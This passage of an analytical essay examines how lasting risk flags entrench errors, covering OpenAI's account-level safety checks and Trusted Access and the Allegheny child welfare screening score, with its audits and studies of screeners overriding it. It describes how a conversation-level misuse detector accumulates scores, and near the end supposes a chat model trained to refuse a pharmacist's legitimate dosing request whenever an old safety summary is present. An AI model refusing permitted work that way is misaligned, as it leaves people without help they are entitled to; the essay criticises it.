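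Replacing it with a fixed period would help her less than one might expect. She would get out after 30 conversations, but would then have a 96% chance of qualifying again during the next 30. Expiry helps people who were flagged by chance, but does little for someone whose job keeps triggering false flags. Fixing that takes either a better detector or a way to give the detector information about the job.

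Accumulation can also produce a ratchet inside a single conversation. Corll adds up evidence for a good reason: an average would give a conversation with 20 suspicious messages the same score as one with a single suspicious message of the same strength. The detector's score is built from

- the score of the most suspicious message so far;
- 0.45 times the share of messages that contain any suspicious phrase;
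- 0.15 for each kind of suspicious phrase after the first.

Corll's formula blocks at 0.7. In one of his examples, four messages score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5 and contain two kinds of suspicious phrase, for a total of 0.875. Only the formula's middle term can fall, so the user would have to send 15 more messages without a suspicious phrase to get back under 0.7, though one message had been enough to go over it. If a third kind of phrase had come up, the total could never drop below 0.8.

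OpenAI has not disclosed whether the extra checking itself produces flags that extend the period, and this is its most important omission. If it does, OpenAI's rule contains the same feedback loop as Ruth's filter, and the user moves down the table. An ordinary user whose rate rose from 1.2% to 5% would wait twice as long. The checking could produce flags in at least two ways. A monitor that looks at more context may find the same old conversation again and count it as new evidence. And a user who meets more refusals will rephrase more often, which can itself look suspicious. OpenAI advises people to try again with a narrower request. Corll's detector adds 0.7, enough for a block on its own, when someone sends several long and very similar messages in a row, though OpenAI has not described a rule of that kind.

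The extra check could instead shorten the user's stay by clearing false alarms, if it is more accurate than the first one and only the requests it confirms as risky count toward the period. The system card describes a similar step for single answers to Astra users, in which one classifier pauses the reply and a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the reply resumes. The card does not specify whether the initial alarm still counts against the account.

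OpenAI has also not disclosed how many flags trigger account-level treatment, how far back "recent" goes, or how many accounts are affected. It reports a safety score for Astra's stricter biology setting but not how often that setting wrongly refuses harmless requests. Some of this secrecy is reasonable because exact thresholds would help attackers stay just below them, but a false positive rate would help them much less. OpenAI considers past or repeat violations when it chooses a penalty, so an old mistaken finding might make a later penalty heavier even after the account-level checks have ended.

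### Trusted Access as the way out

OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and offers Trusted Access to people whose legitimate work it affects. OpenAI now calls the cyber programme Daybreak and divides it into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as reviewing code and fixing flaws, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attack testing with specialised models.

According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, an individual applying for Blue must be an adult in a supported region, pay for an eligible plan and pass an identity check. The applicant must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. At least one must be an approved physical security key, not a passkey on a phone. Users who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently. If OpenAI refuses an application, support can neither overrule the decision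 nor explain the checks behind it. Organisations apply through a separate process.

Approval can make a large difference. In OpenAI's tests of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% under its standard safeguards and 90% with Blue. Astra completed 2.4% and 92%, respectively. But according to the November version of the troubleshooting guide, Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, so approved users who want fewer refusals have to choose GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, or qualify for Red. Some safety messages remain even then.

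Access for biology is even more restricted. OpenAI admits eligible researchers at approved organisations, so an independent scientist or a novelist writing about a virus has no obvious way to get access.

Trusted Access therefore most helps the security professional in the bottom row of the table, whose work really does resemble an attack. It suits the developer with the export tool much less well, because he would have to buy a security key and enter a cybersecurity programme to do work he doesn't regard as cybersecurity. Checking who the applicant is also doesn't establish whether the earlier flags were right, and OpenAI does not say whether approval clears them.

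Users can also lose approval through no fault of their own. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed Blue access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and invited those users to reapply under the current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

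## How the Allegheny child welfare score is built

Far more is public about Allegheny County's risk score than about OpenAI's account checks. Child welfare workers in the county, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the score since August 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches county records on the household and produces the score, which ranges from 1 to 20. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) describes the tool as the first of its kind in child welfare. The developers published the tool's inputs, and the county later gave outside auditors its data and the formula's weights.

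### From the phone call to the score

State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect. The county decides whether to investigate other reports, such as those about homelessness or a parent's drug use. In 2017, 11,751 of the 15,768 reports were discretionary. A screener takes down the details, looks up the family and rates the danger by her own judgment. She then runs the tool and discusses the report with a supervisor.

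*Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) describes how the first version of the score was built. Allegheny County already linked its records across departments, so the developers could combine child welfare files with data on jail, juvenile probation, public benefits and publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment. They created more than 800 variables about the child, the other children, the parents and the alleged perpetrator, such as the number of reports in the past 90 or 365 days. They kept 112, using statistical cut-offs they admit were "rather arbitrary". A regression model weights each variable and combines them into an estimated probability.

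Software then ranks the estimates and divides them into twenty groups of equal size. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5% of the historical sample, which is easy to mistake for a 95% chance of harm. In tests of version 2, about 55% of the reports with a child who scored 20 led to a child's removal from home within two years. The scores also cover unequal ranges of estimated risk. Two children who both score 19 can differ more in estimated risk than a child who scores 6 and another who scores 10, according to *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018).

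The county has changed the tool several times.

| Version | In use | Outcome it predicts | Main inputs added or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal; another report to the hotline | Included public benefits and mental health diagnoses |
| 2 | From November 2018 | Removal only | Added birth records and the current allegation; dropped public benefits and most mental health data |
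| 3 | In use by 2023 | Removal only | Included diagnoses again |

Under the current high-risk protocol, a score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16 makes investigation the default. The screener sees the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number. Supervisors often override the default, but they must justify this in writing. A low-risk protocol makes screening out the default.

When version 2 began, 24% of reports met the high-risk criteria and only 4% met the low-risk criteria, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), so the default was to investigate six times as often as to leave a family alone. The low-risk group originally covered only scores up to 10 in households where every child was at least 12 years old. The county has since widened it to scores up to 12 where every child is at least 7.

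### Why the developers chose removal as the label

To measure the risk of harm directly, the developers would have needed a group of reported children whom the county left alone for two years. No such group existed, because the county had investigated about half of the reports. Confirmed maltreatment was not a usable label either, because it was not very meaningfully defined for reports that the county could choose whether to investigate. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare. In nearly five years of data, the developers found only 21 children who had been reported more than 50 days before such an event. Staff had screened out ten of them, which is a strong argument for trying to improve screening decisions.

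The first version therefore predicted two other outcomes. One model estimated the chance that a child would be removed within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance of a new report within two years if it didn't. The screener saw the higher of the two scores.

Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) defends predicting new reports on the grounds that they come from the community and are therefore independent of the agency. But a child can be reported more often without being in more danger. Parents in a custody dispute may call repeatedly about the same issue, and a family that sees more teachers, doctors and police officers has more people who might report it. The version 2 report acknowledges the custody problem and adds that racial disproportion is greatest at the reporting stage, so a model of future reports tends to overrepresent Black children.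 Hospital records also suggested that this model added nothing useful to the removal model. Version 2 dropped the model of future reports.

The case for predicting removal is stronger. Removal usually indicates serious concern about a child's safety, and hotline staff don't decide it. Chouldechova and colleagues chose it partly to avoid a feedback loop in which workers see a prediction and then confirm it. The county calls the outcome "reasonably independent" of its child welfare system because a judge orders each removal and parents, children and the county all have lawyers. The county also hides the score from investigators and the courts, so that a high score can't make them more suspicious.

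Even with these protections, removal still depends partly on the agency's earlier choices. A judge rules on cases in which the county is a party, and the county learns most about the families it investigates. In the historical data, 13% of children in investigated reports were in foster care within two years, compared with 5% of children whose reports staff had screened out. Some of that gap presumably reflects good screening. But if a score leads to an investigation that would not otherwise have happened, it can also lead to a removal, even if nobody after the hotline sees the score.

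The developers trained versions 1 and 2 on reports from 2010 to 2014, and the follow-up for version 2 ended on 31 July 2016, just before the tool went into use. The tool therefore did not affect the training data, but screeners' and investigators' suspicions about families could have. A model trained on removals after August 2016 could also reflect the tool's influence.

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that removal may track maltreatment more closely for some racial groups than for others, because of differences in reporting, screening and investigation. They say this problem is arguably worse for scores that use arrests to measure crime. They also trained and tested the model only on investigated cases, although the hotline uses it for reports not yet investigated.

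In the early tests, the developers also mistakenly put some children in the training data and their siblings in the test data. Since siblings often have the same outcome, the model looked more accurate than it was. The county later lowered its published accuracy figure for version 1 to 70%, from the 76% to 77% in the original report. This figure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later removed had a higher score than one who was not. Random scores would give an AUC of 50%.

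### What hospital records add

Hospital injury records help check whether the score predicts harm to children or only the agency's behaviour. The developers linked county records with records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital, which most children in the county use. In the first comparison, children with a score of 20 were 21 times as likely as children with a score of 1 to have a hospital visit for a self-inflicted injury, and 17 times as likely to have one for a physical assault. They were only 1.4 times as likely to have one for an accidental fall. This is encouraging because a score that only identified families who often go to hospital should have predicted falls about as well as assaults.

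However, the first comparison used each child's highest score and counted injuries from before and after the report, so an injury could have prompted the report that produced the score. A second comparison in the version 2 report counts only hospital visits after a child was reported. It uses odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, to compare children whose reports met the high-risk criteria with all others.

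| Hospital visit after the report | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The score predicts later injuries, though much less strongly than the first comparison suggested. The table includes cancer as a test, because a child welfare score should not predict it. The cancer ratio for all children was 1.23, which could easily be due to chance, and the developers concluded that the score identifies only abuse-related risk. But for children who are not Black, the cancer ratio was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly higher than their ratio for injuries from abuse. Some of the link between the score and injuries in this group may therefore reflect which families use the hospital.

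A later published analysis found no link between the score and cancer. According to Contemporary Pediatrics, the analysis found abuse-related injury rates of 2.0 per 1,000 high-risk children and 0.2 per 1,000 low-risk children. The high-risk rate was ten times the low-risk rate, but 998 of every 1,000 high-risk children had no such injury in the hospital data.

The racial difference in the table is harder to interpret. When the developers checked scores against removals, children who were not Black scored slightly too high relative to Black children. When they checked scores against injuries, a high score predicted injury less strongly for Black children. One explanation is label contamination. If the agency and the courts had removed Black children at lower levels of danger, a model trained on removals would learn to give Black children higher scores for the same level of danger. The Centre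 for Social Data Analytics, the Auckland research group behind the tool, instead takes the hospital results as a sign that the system may be under-protecting White children. Both explanations could be true, since both involve different thresholds for different families. The ratios could also differ because lower-scoring Black children had more injuries for other reasons, such as worse housing, which would reduce the contrast with high-scoring Black children.

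### Facts that never expire

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that analyses data on rights abuses, published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool. The county had given them records from 2010 to 2014, the model's weights and three months of live data from early 2021. They mostly studied an updated version 2, which they call version 2.1.

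Their most important finding for long-lived risk records concerns inputs they call "ever-in" variables. Each is 1 if a person has ever appeared in a particular county system and 0 otherwise, so it can change from 0 to 1 but never back, like an "ever flagged" mark on an account.

Suppose a father spent one night in the county jail in 2009 and prosecutors dropped the charge. In 2021 a teacher reports that his son keeps missing school. The version 2 inputs include the number of months a parent spent in jail in the past year and the past three years, which are both zero for him. But if the report names him as the alleged perpetrator, the tool also checks whether he was ever in the jail, and this input treats a stay in 2009 the same as one last week. A parent's own juvenile probation also counts, however old it is, if the county still has the record.

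The county says that a score is not permanent, because it changes when the underlying data change. This is true of the total score, which can fall over time because most counts of earlier reports cover fixed periods of up to 548 days. Pennsylvania also requires the deletion of unfounded reports after a year and 120 days, and of some founded reports after five years and 120 days. The tool can't use deleted reports. But a night in jail on a dropped charge still counts toward a family's score, even after a confirmed finding of neglect has been deleted.

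The temporary inputs can still produce a feedback loop. Version 2 counts the cases that the county has opened on members of the household in the past 180, 365 or 548 days. A high score can lead to an investigation and then to an open case, which becomes an input to the next score. Hiding the score from investigators doesn't prevent this. The developers' report omits the weights, so readers can't tell how much an open case raises the next score, but the effect should at least fade after a year and a half without a new case.

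The permanent inputs affect some groups much more than others. In the 2010–2014 data, 65% of reported households with a Black member had someone with a jail record, compared with 40% of other households. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27% and 9%. Whether someone has a record depends on policing as well as their behaviour.

The auditors then retrained the model without the permanent inputs. Its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, which means that in 1,000 pairs of children, where one child was later removed from home and the other was not, the new model would rank about two more pairs in the wrong order. The accuracy argument for keeping these inputs is very weak by this measure. However, the developers consider accuracy among the highest-risk reports more important to the county than the AUC, and a small average change can hide a larger one in that group.

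Removing the permanent inputs also did little to narrow the racial gap. Among reports that named five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Without the permanent inputs, the gap shrank from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, or by about a tenth. The other inputs evidently carry much of the same information. The best reason to drop the permanent ones is that they make an old event count against a family indefinitely and add almost nothing to the prediction.

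### One score for the whole household

The tool estimates each child's risk separately, but the screener sees only the highest score or the protocol label based on it. In an example from the audit, three children aged 5, 10 and 15 score 5, 10 and 18, and the report concerns the five-year-old. The screener sees "High-Risk Protocol" because of the 15-year-old's score and cannot see that the five-year-old's score is low.

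Using the highest child's score for the whole family tends to give larger families higher scores, even if each child's risk is no greater. The scale is built so that about 15% of children score 18 or more. If scores within a family were independent, the chance that at least one of three children reached 18 would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. Siblings share parents and many of the same records, so the real increase is smaller.

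On the 2010–2014 data, the auditors found that Black children and other children received most individual scores at similar rates, except for scores of 1 and 20. After combining the scores and applying the high-risk protocol, the tool would have marked 33% of Black households as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households also had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children, so household size does not explain the difference. These figures don't show how screeners would have acted on the tool's recommendations.

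Using the highest score is sensible because an investigator visits a home rather than a single child, and one child in serious danger is enough to justify a visit. An average could be low if that child had two safe siblings. Showing only the alleged victim's score would not work well, because staff told the developers that which child is recorded as the victim is somewhat arbitrary. But these reasons don't require hiding the other scores. A screener who saw 5, 10 and 18 could still order a visit, and would know that the concern was about the teenager.

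The choice also affects how accurate the tool appears. The developers mostly reported its accuracy for individual children, although the county uses it on households. The auditors tried six combinations of ways to assign scores and count outcomes. The tool often did best under the developers' method, and it sometimes had more false positives and larger racial differences under methods closer to its actual use.

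### Families with disabilities

Version 2.1 had three inputs from public behavioural health services, which cover mental health and addiction. Two recorded whether the alleged victim or the alleged perpetrator had ever used these services. The third counted the days since a parent's last contact with them, so it was the only one that could reflect a long recovery.

The auditors found people in the data who matched on every input except the alleged perpetrator's behavioural health history. Those with the history scored between 0 and 3 points higher. Three extra points can move a household from 15, where the screener has full discretion, to 18, where investigation is the default. Retraining the model without the behavioural health data barely changed the AUC.

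The records cover only public services. A parent treated for depression at a public clinic appears in them, while a parent who gets the same treatment from a private therapist does not. The input therefore partly measures who depends on public care, and it could penalise a parent for getting help. According to HRDAG, the US Department of Justice shared the concern that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. Most mental health data had already been removed from version 2, but only because the diagnosis categories had changed and no longer matched the historical data. The developers planned to restore the inputs once they had reorganised them.

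### The county's answer

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. In April 2024, Allegheny County DHS released a review of research on the tool. The review does not list the audit among its references, but it responds to the general charge of racial bias by citing studies in which racial gaps in investigations and removals narrowed after the county introduced the tool. That would be compatible with the audit, because a tool can recommend investigating Black households more often than others and still reduce the gap if the people who decided without it had treated the two groups even more unequally.

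The county's older defence also compares the score with what came before it. Screeners could already look up a father's jail record before 2016, but one might treat it as decisive and another ignore it. The developers calculated that staff had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, only 1% of which led to a removal, and had screened out about one in four of the highest-risk cases. This is a good argument for a consistent summary of the records but a weak one for permanent inputs, because the model lost little accuracy without them.

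### Why families could not contest the score

As of 2019, only the screener and her supervisor could see the score. The auditors cite reporting that many families did not know the county used such a tool. Screeners could not have explained a score in detail because they did not see the input values. They could report a score that looked wrong, but they could not change it.

The software that matches records from different departments can miss some if the county has given one person two identification numbers. The screener would then see a score based on an incomplete history. A parent might be able to correct it, but the family would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

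The county had a good reason to keep the score from investigators. Its ethical reviewers had warned about stigma and confirmation bias, and an investigator who knows that a family scored 20 may see neglect in an untidy kitchen. But the county could still show the score to parents and their lawyers.

Accounts differ on how much say families had beforehand. Chouldechova and colleagues write that the developers and county leaders met several times with families in the child welfare system. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) points out that the outside stakeholders named in the county's process evaluation were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. At community meetings, presenters explained that the tool used only data the county already held. This addressed a worry about new data collection but didn't settle whether an old record should count toward the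 score.

Seeing the score would have helped with factual errors, but it would have done little for the father who spent a night in jail, because his record is correct. He would have to persuade the county to stop counting it, which he couldn't do through a procedure for correcting data.

### When an assistant would have the same problem

The finding about permanent inputs applies to an AI assistant only if its risk profile includes facts that count against the user permanently, such as "ever flagged for violence" or a closed account that counts against every later account. It would not apply to a flag or safety summary that actually expires. Scoring an account by its most alarming conversation would resemble the household rule, particularly if a family shares the account.

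A company that trains its risk score on its own past enforcement, or checks the score against it, faces the same problem as using removal as a label. The problem could be worse than in Allegheny County, where a judge ruled on removals and the developers could compare the score with hospital records.

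## What happened when screening workers used child welfare scores

A flaw in the Allegheny score harms a family only if someone acts on the score. Screeners and supervisors can override it, and researchers have measured how often they do and what happened to the children afterwards. Most of this research is on Allegheny County, but the strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of a similar score from the same developers in a Colorado county.

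### A fault that produced wrong scores

During the tool's first year and a half, a software fault gave screeners wrong scores for some families. Queries to the county's databases sometimes returned a zero instead of the real value, so a mother with four earlier reports could appear to have none. The county fixed the fault, disclosed it and let researchers study its effects, which would have been unethical to test deliberately. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores displayed. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to change which rule applied to the family.

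Workers clearly used the tool, because they screened in different reports after it arrived. The share they screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many reports as its staff could handle. In version 1, a removal score of 18 or more put a "mandatory" label on the report, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. Among reports whose correct score was that high, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

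Screening workers sometimes overrode the tool. They screened in 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Families with a mistaken label were therefore less likely to be investigated, but their chance of an investigation was still better than even.

Workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a shown score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations mostly supported these choices. More than half of the families with scores that were too low received services, compared with 15% of the others. When scores were too high, workers' decisions differed clearly only in the top band, where they screened in fewer of the families whose scores should have been lower.

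Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova returned to the data in a longer paper with nearly the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They could partly predict the errors from the families' data, so the errors were not random. Families whose scores were too low may also have had more serious allegations against them. If so, workers could have screened them in because of the allegations, without noticing anything odd about the scores.

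The follow-up also found only 41 reports with a mistaken mandatory label. If the 57% comes from a similar number, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the difference from 66% could be due to chance. Reports with a mistaken label were, if anything, more likely to lead to an investigation than similar reports without one, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. Neither result was statistically significant at the researchers' strict 1% level, but both suggest that investigators visited some homes unnecessarily because of the label.

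This weakness matters for lasting risk records because the usual worry is about scores that are too high, and the fault mostly made them too low. It often hid a mandatory label that should have appeared and rarely added one that should not have.

### What the score would have done alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton et al., 2022) compares workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy under which the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. Between August 2016 and May 2018, that policy would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who saw the score but made their own decisions, screened in 62% of Black children and 53% of white children, a gap of 9 points.

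Workers often disagreed with the score, in both directions. They screened out 22.3% of all Black children despite a high score and screened in 13.1% despite a lower one. For white children, the figures were 17.6% and 19.5%. (Cheng and colleagues print 29.5% for the last figure, but their totals give 19.5%.) Together, these disagreements narrowed the gap by lowering the number of Black children investigated and slightly raising the number of white children investigated.

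The choice of 15 as the cutoff affects the result. The tool's "high risk" band began at 15, and that cutoff produces roughly as many investigations as the county carried out, but it also gives the second-largest gap of any cutoff from 10 to 20. Workers' decisions had a smaller gap than the score alone at every cutoff in that range. Fogliato and colleagues ran a similar comparison that held the number of investigations constant, and found a gap of 15 points for the score alone.

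The county objects that it never let the tool decide by itself. Two of the tool's developers make the same point in a later paper, where they call the comparison "purely theoretical". They are right that the county did not cause a 20-point gap. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they made the comparison because critics fear a future county might automate the decision to save money. The comparison also shows how much of the fairness of the final decisions came from the workers.

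To find out how the workers did it, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. Nine of the thirteen thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with county services and too low if they had little. The 2023 audit found something similar in the tool's inputs, and the workers adjusted for it case by case. One caseworker correctly guessed that a family with a long history would score high. The score was 20, but she wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing. Another wanted to override a low-risk default because a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine, and someone had reported this before.

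Several workers said they paid no attention to race. Five caseworkers said they tried to allow for the fact that people report Black families more readily. These interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, so they offer a plausible explanation for the smaller gap but can't confirm it.

By one measure, the score alone would have been right 51.0% of the time, while the workers were right 46.5% of the time. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was later removed or the subject of another report soon afterwards, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. But workers told the researchers they were trying to judge whether a child was safe now, which is different from whether a court would remove the child within two years. A removal also becomes more likely once the county investigates, so the measure can't show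 what would have happened to the children about whom the score and the workers disagreed.

A smaller racial gap is also not necessarily fairer. It would be a failure if workers had narrowed it by leaving Black children in dangerous homes, and Cheng and colleagues did not separate justified differences from unjustified ones. They also note that human discretion can widen racial gaps, as it has when judges have overridden pretrial scores.

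### Whether the tool narrowed the racial gap

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) makes the more practical comparison, between workers with the tool and workers without it, using 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool, still work with the county on other projects, and disclose interests in a data consulting company. The paper gives the most favourable account of the tool's effect on racial disparities and has the most data.

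Before workers had the tool, they screened in reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about White children. After they began using it, the gap fell by 3.3 points. Some of the original gap reflected differences in the reports. After adjusting for the allegation, the person reporting, the children's ages and the score, the original gap was 6.4 points, and it fell by 3.1 points.

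The gap between Black and White children narrowed mainly among the highest-scoring reports. Among reports that would have scored 18 or more, workers without the tool had screened in Black children about 9 percentage points more often than White children. The high-risk protocol made investigation the default for both groups, and this gap fell by 6 percentage points. Much of the change seems to have come from investigating more high-scoring White families, so Black families did not necessarily face fewer investigations.

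For removals, the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county must investigate all of them with or without the tool. Compared with abuse reports, the racial gap in removals within three months of a discretionary report fell by 1.7 points, or 48%. This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 3.5 points to no change. A simpler comparison of the years before and after the tool gives a more precise estimate, a fall of 1.9 points, but something else the county did at the time could have caused that fall.

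Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked for mistakes. The share of reports that workers screened out but that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for White children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. Both declines suggest fewer mistakes. However, among the highest-scoring reports, more investigations ended without a removal than before, as a result of a default that favours investigation. The analysis also treats a removal as proof that the child was in danger, but removals, like the score's own label, depend partly on the agency's decisions.

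Earlier research on the same county was less encouraging. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in the racial gap, and neither did the follow-up.

| Study | Period | Gap before the tool | Gap with the tool | Gap if the score had decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2015 to May 2018 | 11.3 points | 9 points | 20 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 2015 to 2017 | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
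| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 2010 to September 2019 | 10.9 points | 7.6 points | Not estimated |

Rittenhouse and colleagues do not explain this difference directly, saying only that the county's own 2019 evaluation covered 17 months of follow-up and had little power to detect effects. Sample size probably accounts for part of the difference. Fogliato and colleagues had 23,626 reports, fewer than a third as many. By a rough calculation, if the true fall was 3.3 points, a study of that size had about an even chance of detecting it at the 1% level.

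The choice of baseline period also affects the results. Fogliato and colleagues compared the tool's first 17 months with the 19 months before it. The racial gap was lower than usual in the last full quarter before the tool, which would make a later fall look smaller. One unusual quarter affects a 19-month baseline much more than one of six and a half years. The studies also evidently counted different sets of reports, since workers screened in 44% of one sample and about 60% of the other.

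A longer follow-up is a less likely explanation. In the yearly figures from Rittenhouse and colleagues, the gap in screening dropped sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly returned, so the effect should have been largest in a short study. The narrowing lasted only among the highest-scoring reports. Overall, the evidence favours a modest reduction in the gap, with no sign that the tool widened it, but the size of the reduction depends on which years and reports the researchers include.

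### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) was a randomized trial of the tool, which was not possible in the Allegheny studies. It ran in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022 and included 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. A computer randomly assigned each household to a group whose scores workers could see or a group whose scores stayed hidden. Households stayed in the same group if someone reported them again.

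The county's teams of about five people met every weekday morning to decide which calls to investigate. A team heard the full account of a call before one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. Teams didn't have to use the score, and no score made an investigation the default. They wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Children in the group with visible scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.166, or roughly one fewer admission for every 29 children. Chance could still explain the difference (p = 0.068, just above the usual limit of 0.05). The researchers also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into one index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with visible scores (p = 0.046). They had registered the six measures in advance, but not the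 index. All six measures were lower, which is more reassuring than any one of the p-values.

Teams with the score achieved this without investigating more reports. They screened in about 30%, as did teams without it. Surprisingly, seeing the scores did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. They chose differently, and apparently better, among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children screened in by teams with the score, compared with 6% for teams without it. Children screened out by teams with the score also had fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards.

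Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. Teams that saw the score were more likely to mention other children in the family or who had custody, and more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior". The score may have saved them from piecing together the family's history, leaving more time to ask what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. This evidence is only suggestive, because the notes leave out much of each discussion.

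The evidence on race is much weaker. The sample included 170 Black children, about 4% of the total. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With the tool, that gap almost disappeared, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. The gaps in hospital visits by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by half or more, but the change was not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant change, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how a statistics program handled their variables.

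The developers' research centre built the score and ran the random assignment, so the trial was not fully independent of them. It still has an advantage over the Allegheny studies because hospitals recorded the main outcomes without knowing the scores. A drop in removals could have reflected only a change in the agency's behaviour. A drop in child injuries is harder to explain that way, and it is the best evidence that a risk score can protect people.

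### Why workers could correct the score

In both counties, workers had information that the score did not use, because they heard or read what the caller had said that day. Neither the Colorado score nor the first version of the Allegheny score used the current allegation. If a caller describes a bruise, or turns out to be the other parent in a custody dispute, the worker has a reason to depart from the score that is unrelated to old records.

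Allegheny's workers could also open those records themselves. This is probably why they coped with the fault, since the databases still held the right numbers when the tool was using zeros. If a father once spent a night in jail, a screener who opens his file can see that it happened in 2009, which the tool's permanent input doesn't show.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that experience mattered too. The workers in their data had learned to read records before the score was introduced. It is an open question whether people who start the job with the score develop the same skill, and some of Allegheny's screeners could by now have used the tool for ten years.

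Screening workers also made these decisions with colleagues. In Allegheny, a caseworker and a supervisor both read each report, and colleagues often joined the discussion over the cubicle walls. Colorado's teams had to reach a unanimous decision, and the tool seemed to reduce disparities more in larger teams. But a group helps only if its members can affect the result, and one Allegheny caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that she had very little power to say something was wrong.

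Workers in both places considered the call before they looked at the score. No one tested whether this order is what kept them independent in either place, and Fogliato and colleagues report mixed results from experiments elsewhere that asked people to decide before they saw a recommendation.

Showing workers the inputs behind the score might not have helped either. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might then have noticed the false zeros, or might have trusted the neat summary and stopped opening the files. The second possibility is a concern for assistants, because a fluent safety summary is easy to accept as a complete account.

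### How much this says about entrenched error

The studies are strong evidence that workers will not treat a score as final. They are much weaker evidence that a mistake in someone's record will be fixed, because the workers corrected their decisions but not the underlying records or scores.

A caseworker gave Cheng and colleagues an example. The county investigates a family, finds that the parents are coping well and closes the case. Then an anonymous caller reports the same thing, and the tool again gives a high score. A careful screener can look up the recent investigation and screen the report out. But her disagreement doesn't lower the score, and the new call adds to the count of recent reports, so the family depends on every later screener checking the investigation too.

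The error screeners faced was also unusually easy to catch, because the score was wrong but the underlying records were right. Anyone who checked the records could see the discrepancy. If the county had attached another man's jail record to the father's file, the score would have matched the file, and comparing them would have made the screener more confident in the mistake. Only information from outside the county's records, such as a conversation with the father, would have revealed it.

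All of these results are averages. Screening workers can narrow the racial gap and reduce injuries overall while a few families still receive several unjustified visits for the same reason. Settling the question would require following individual families with a known error in their records to see how long it affected them, and none of the studies did this.

### What an assistant would need

These findings apply to an AI assistant only if a person or model considers the stored record before it affects the user, has independent information, and is free to disregard the record. Screeners could act on what callers told them only because they were allowed to override the score, and without that information they would have had no reason to override it.

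The closest equivalent to a screening worker is a human reviewer at OpenAI who reads a flagged conversation in full and can dismiss the flag. But a screener can ask a teacher or a doctor about the family, and the reviewer has no comparable way to learn more about the user.

The chat model is in a more doubtful position. The user's new message is independent of an old safety summary, just as a new call is independent of an old file, but the model may be unable to check the summary against the original conversation. It also has to be free to give Ruth the dose she asks for at work. If the company has trained it to choose the more cautious answer whenever such a summary is present, her new message can't change the outcome, even if it clearly shows that she is a pharmacist with a patient waiting.

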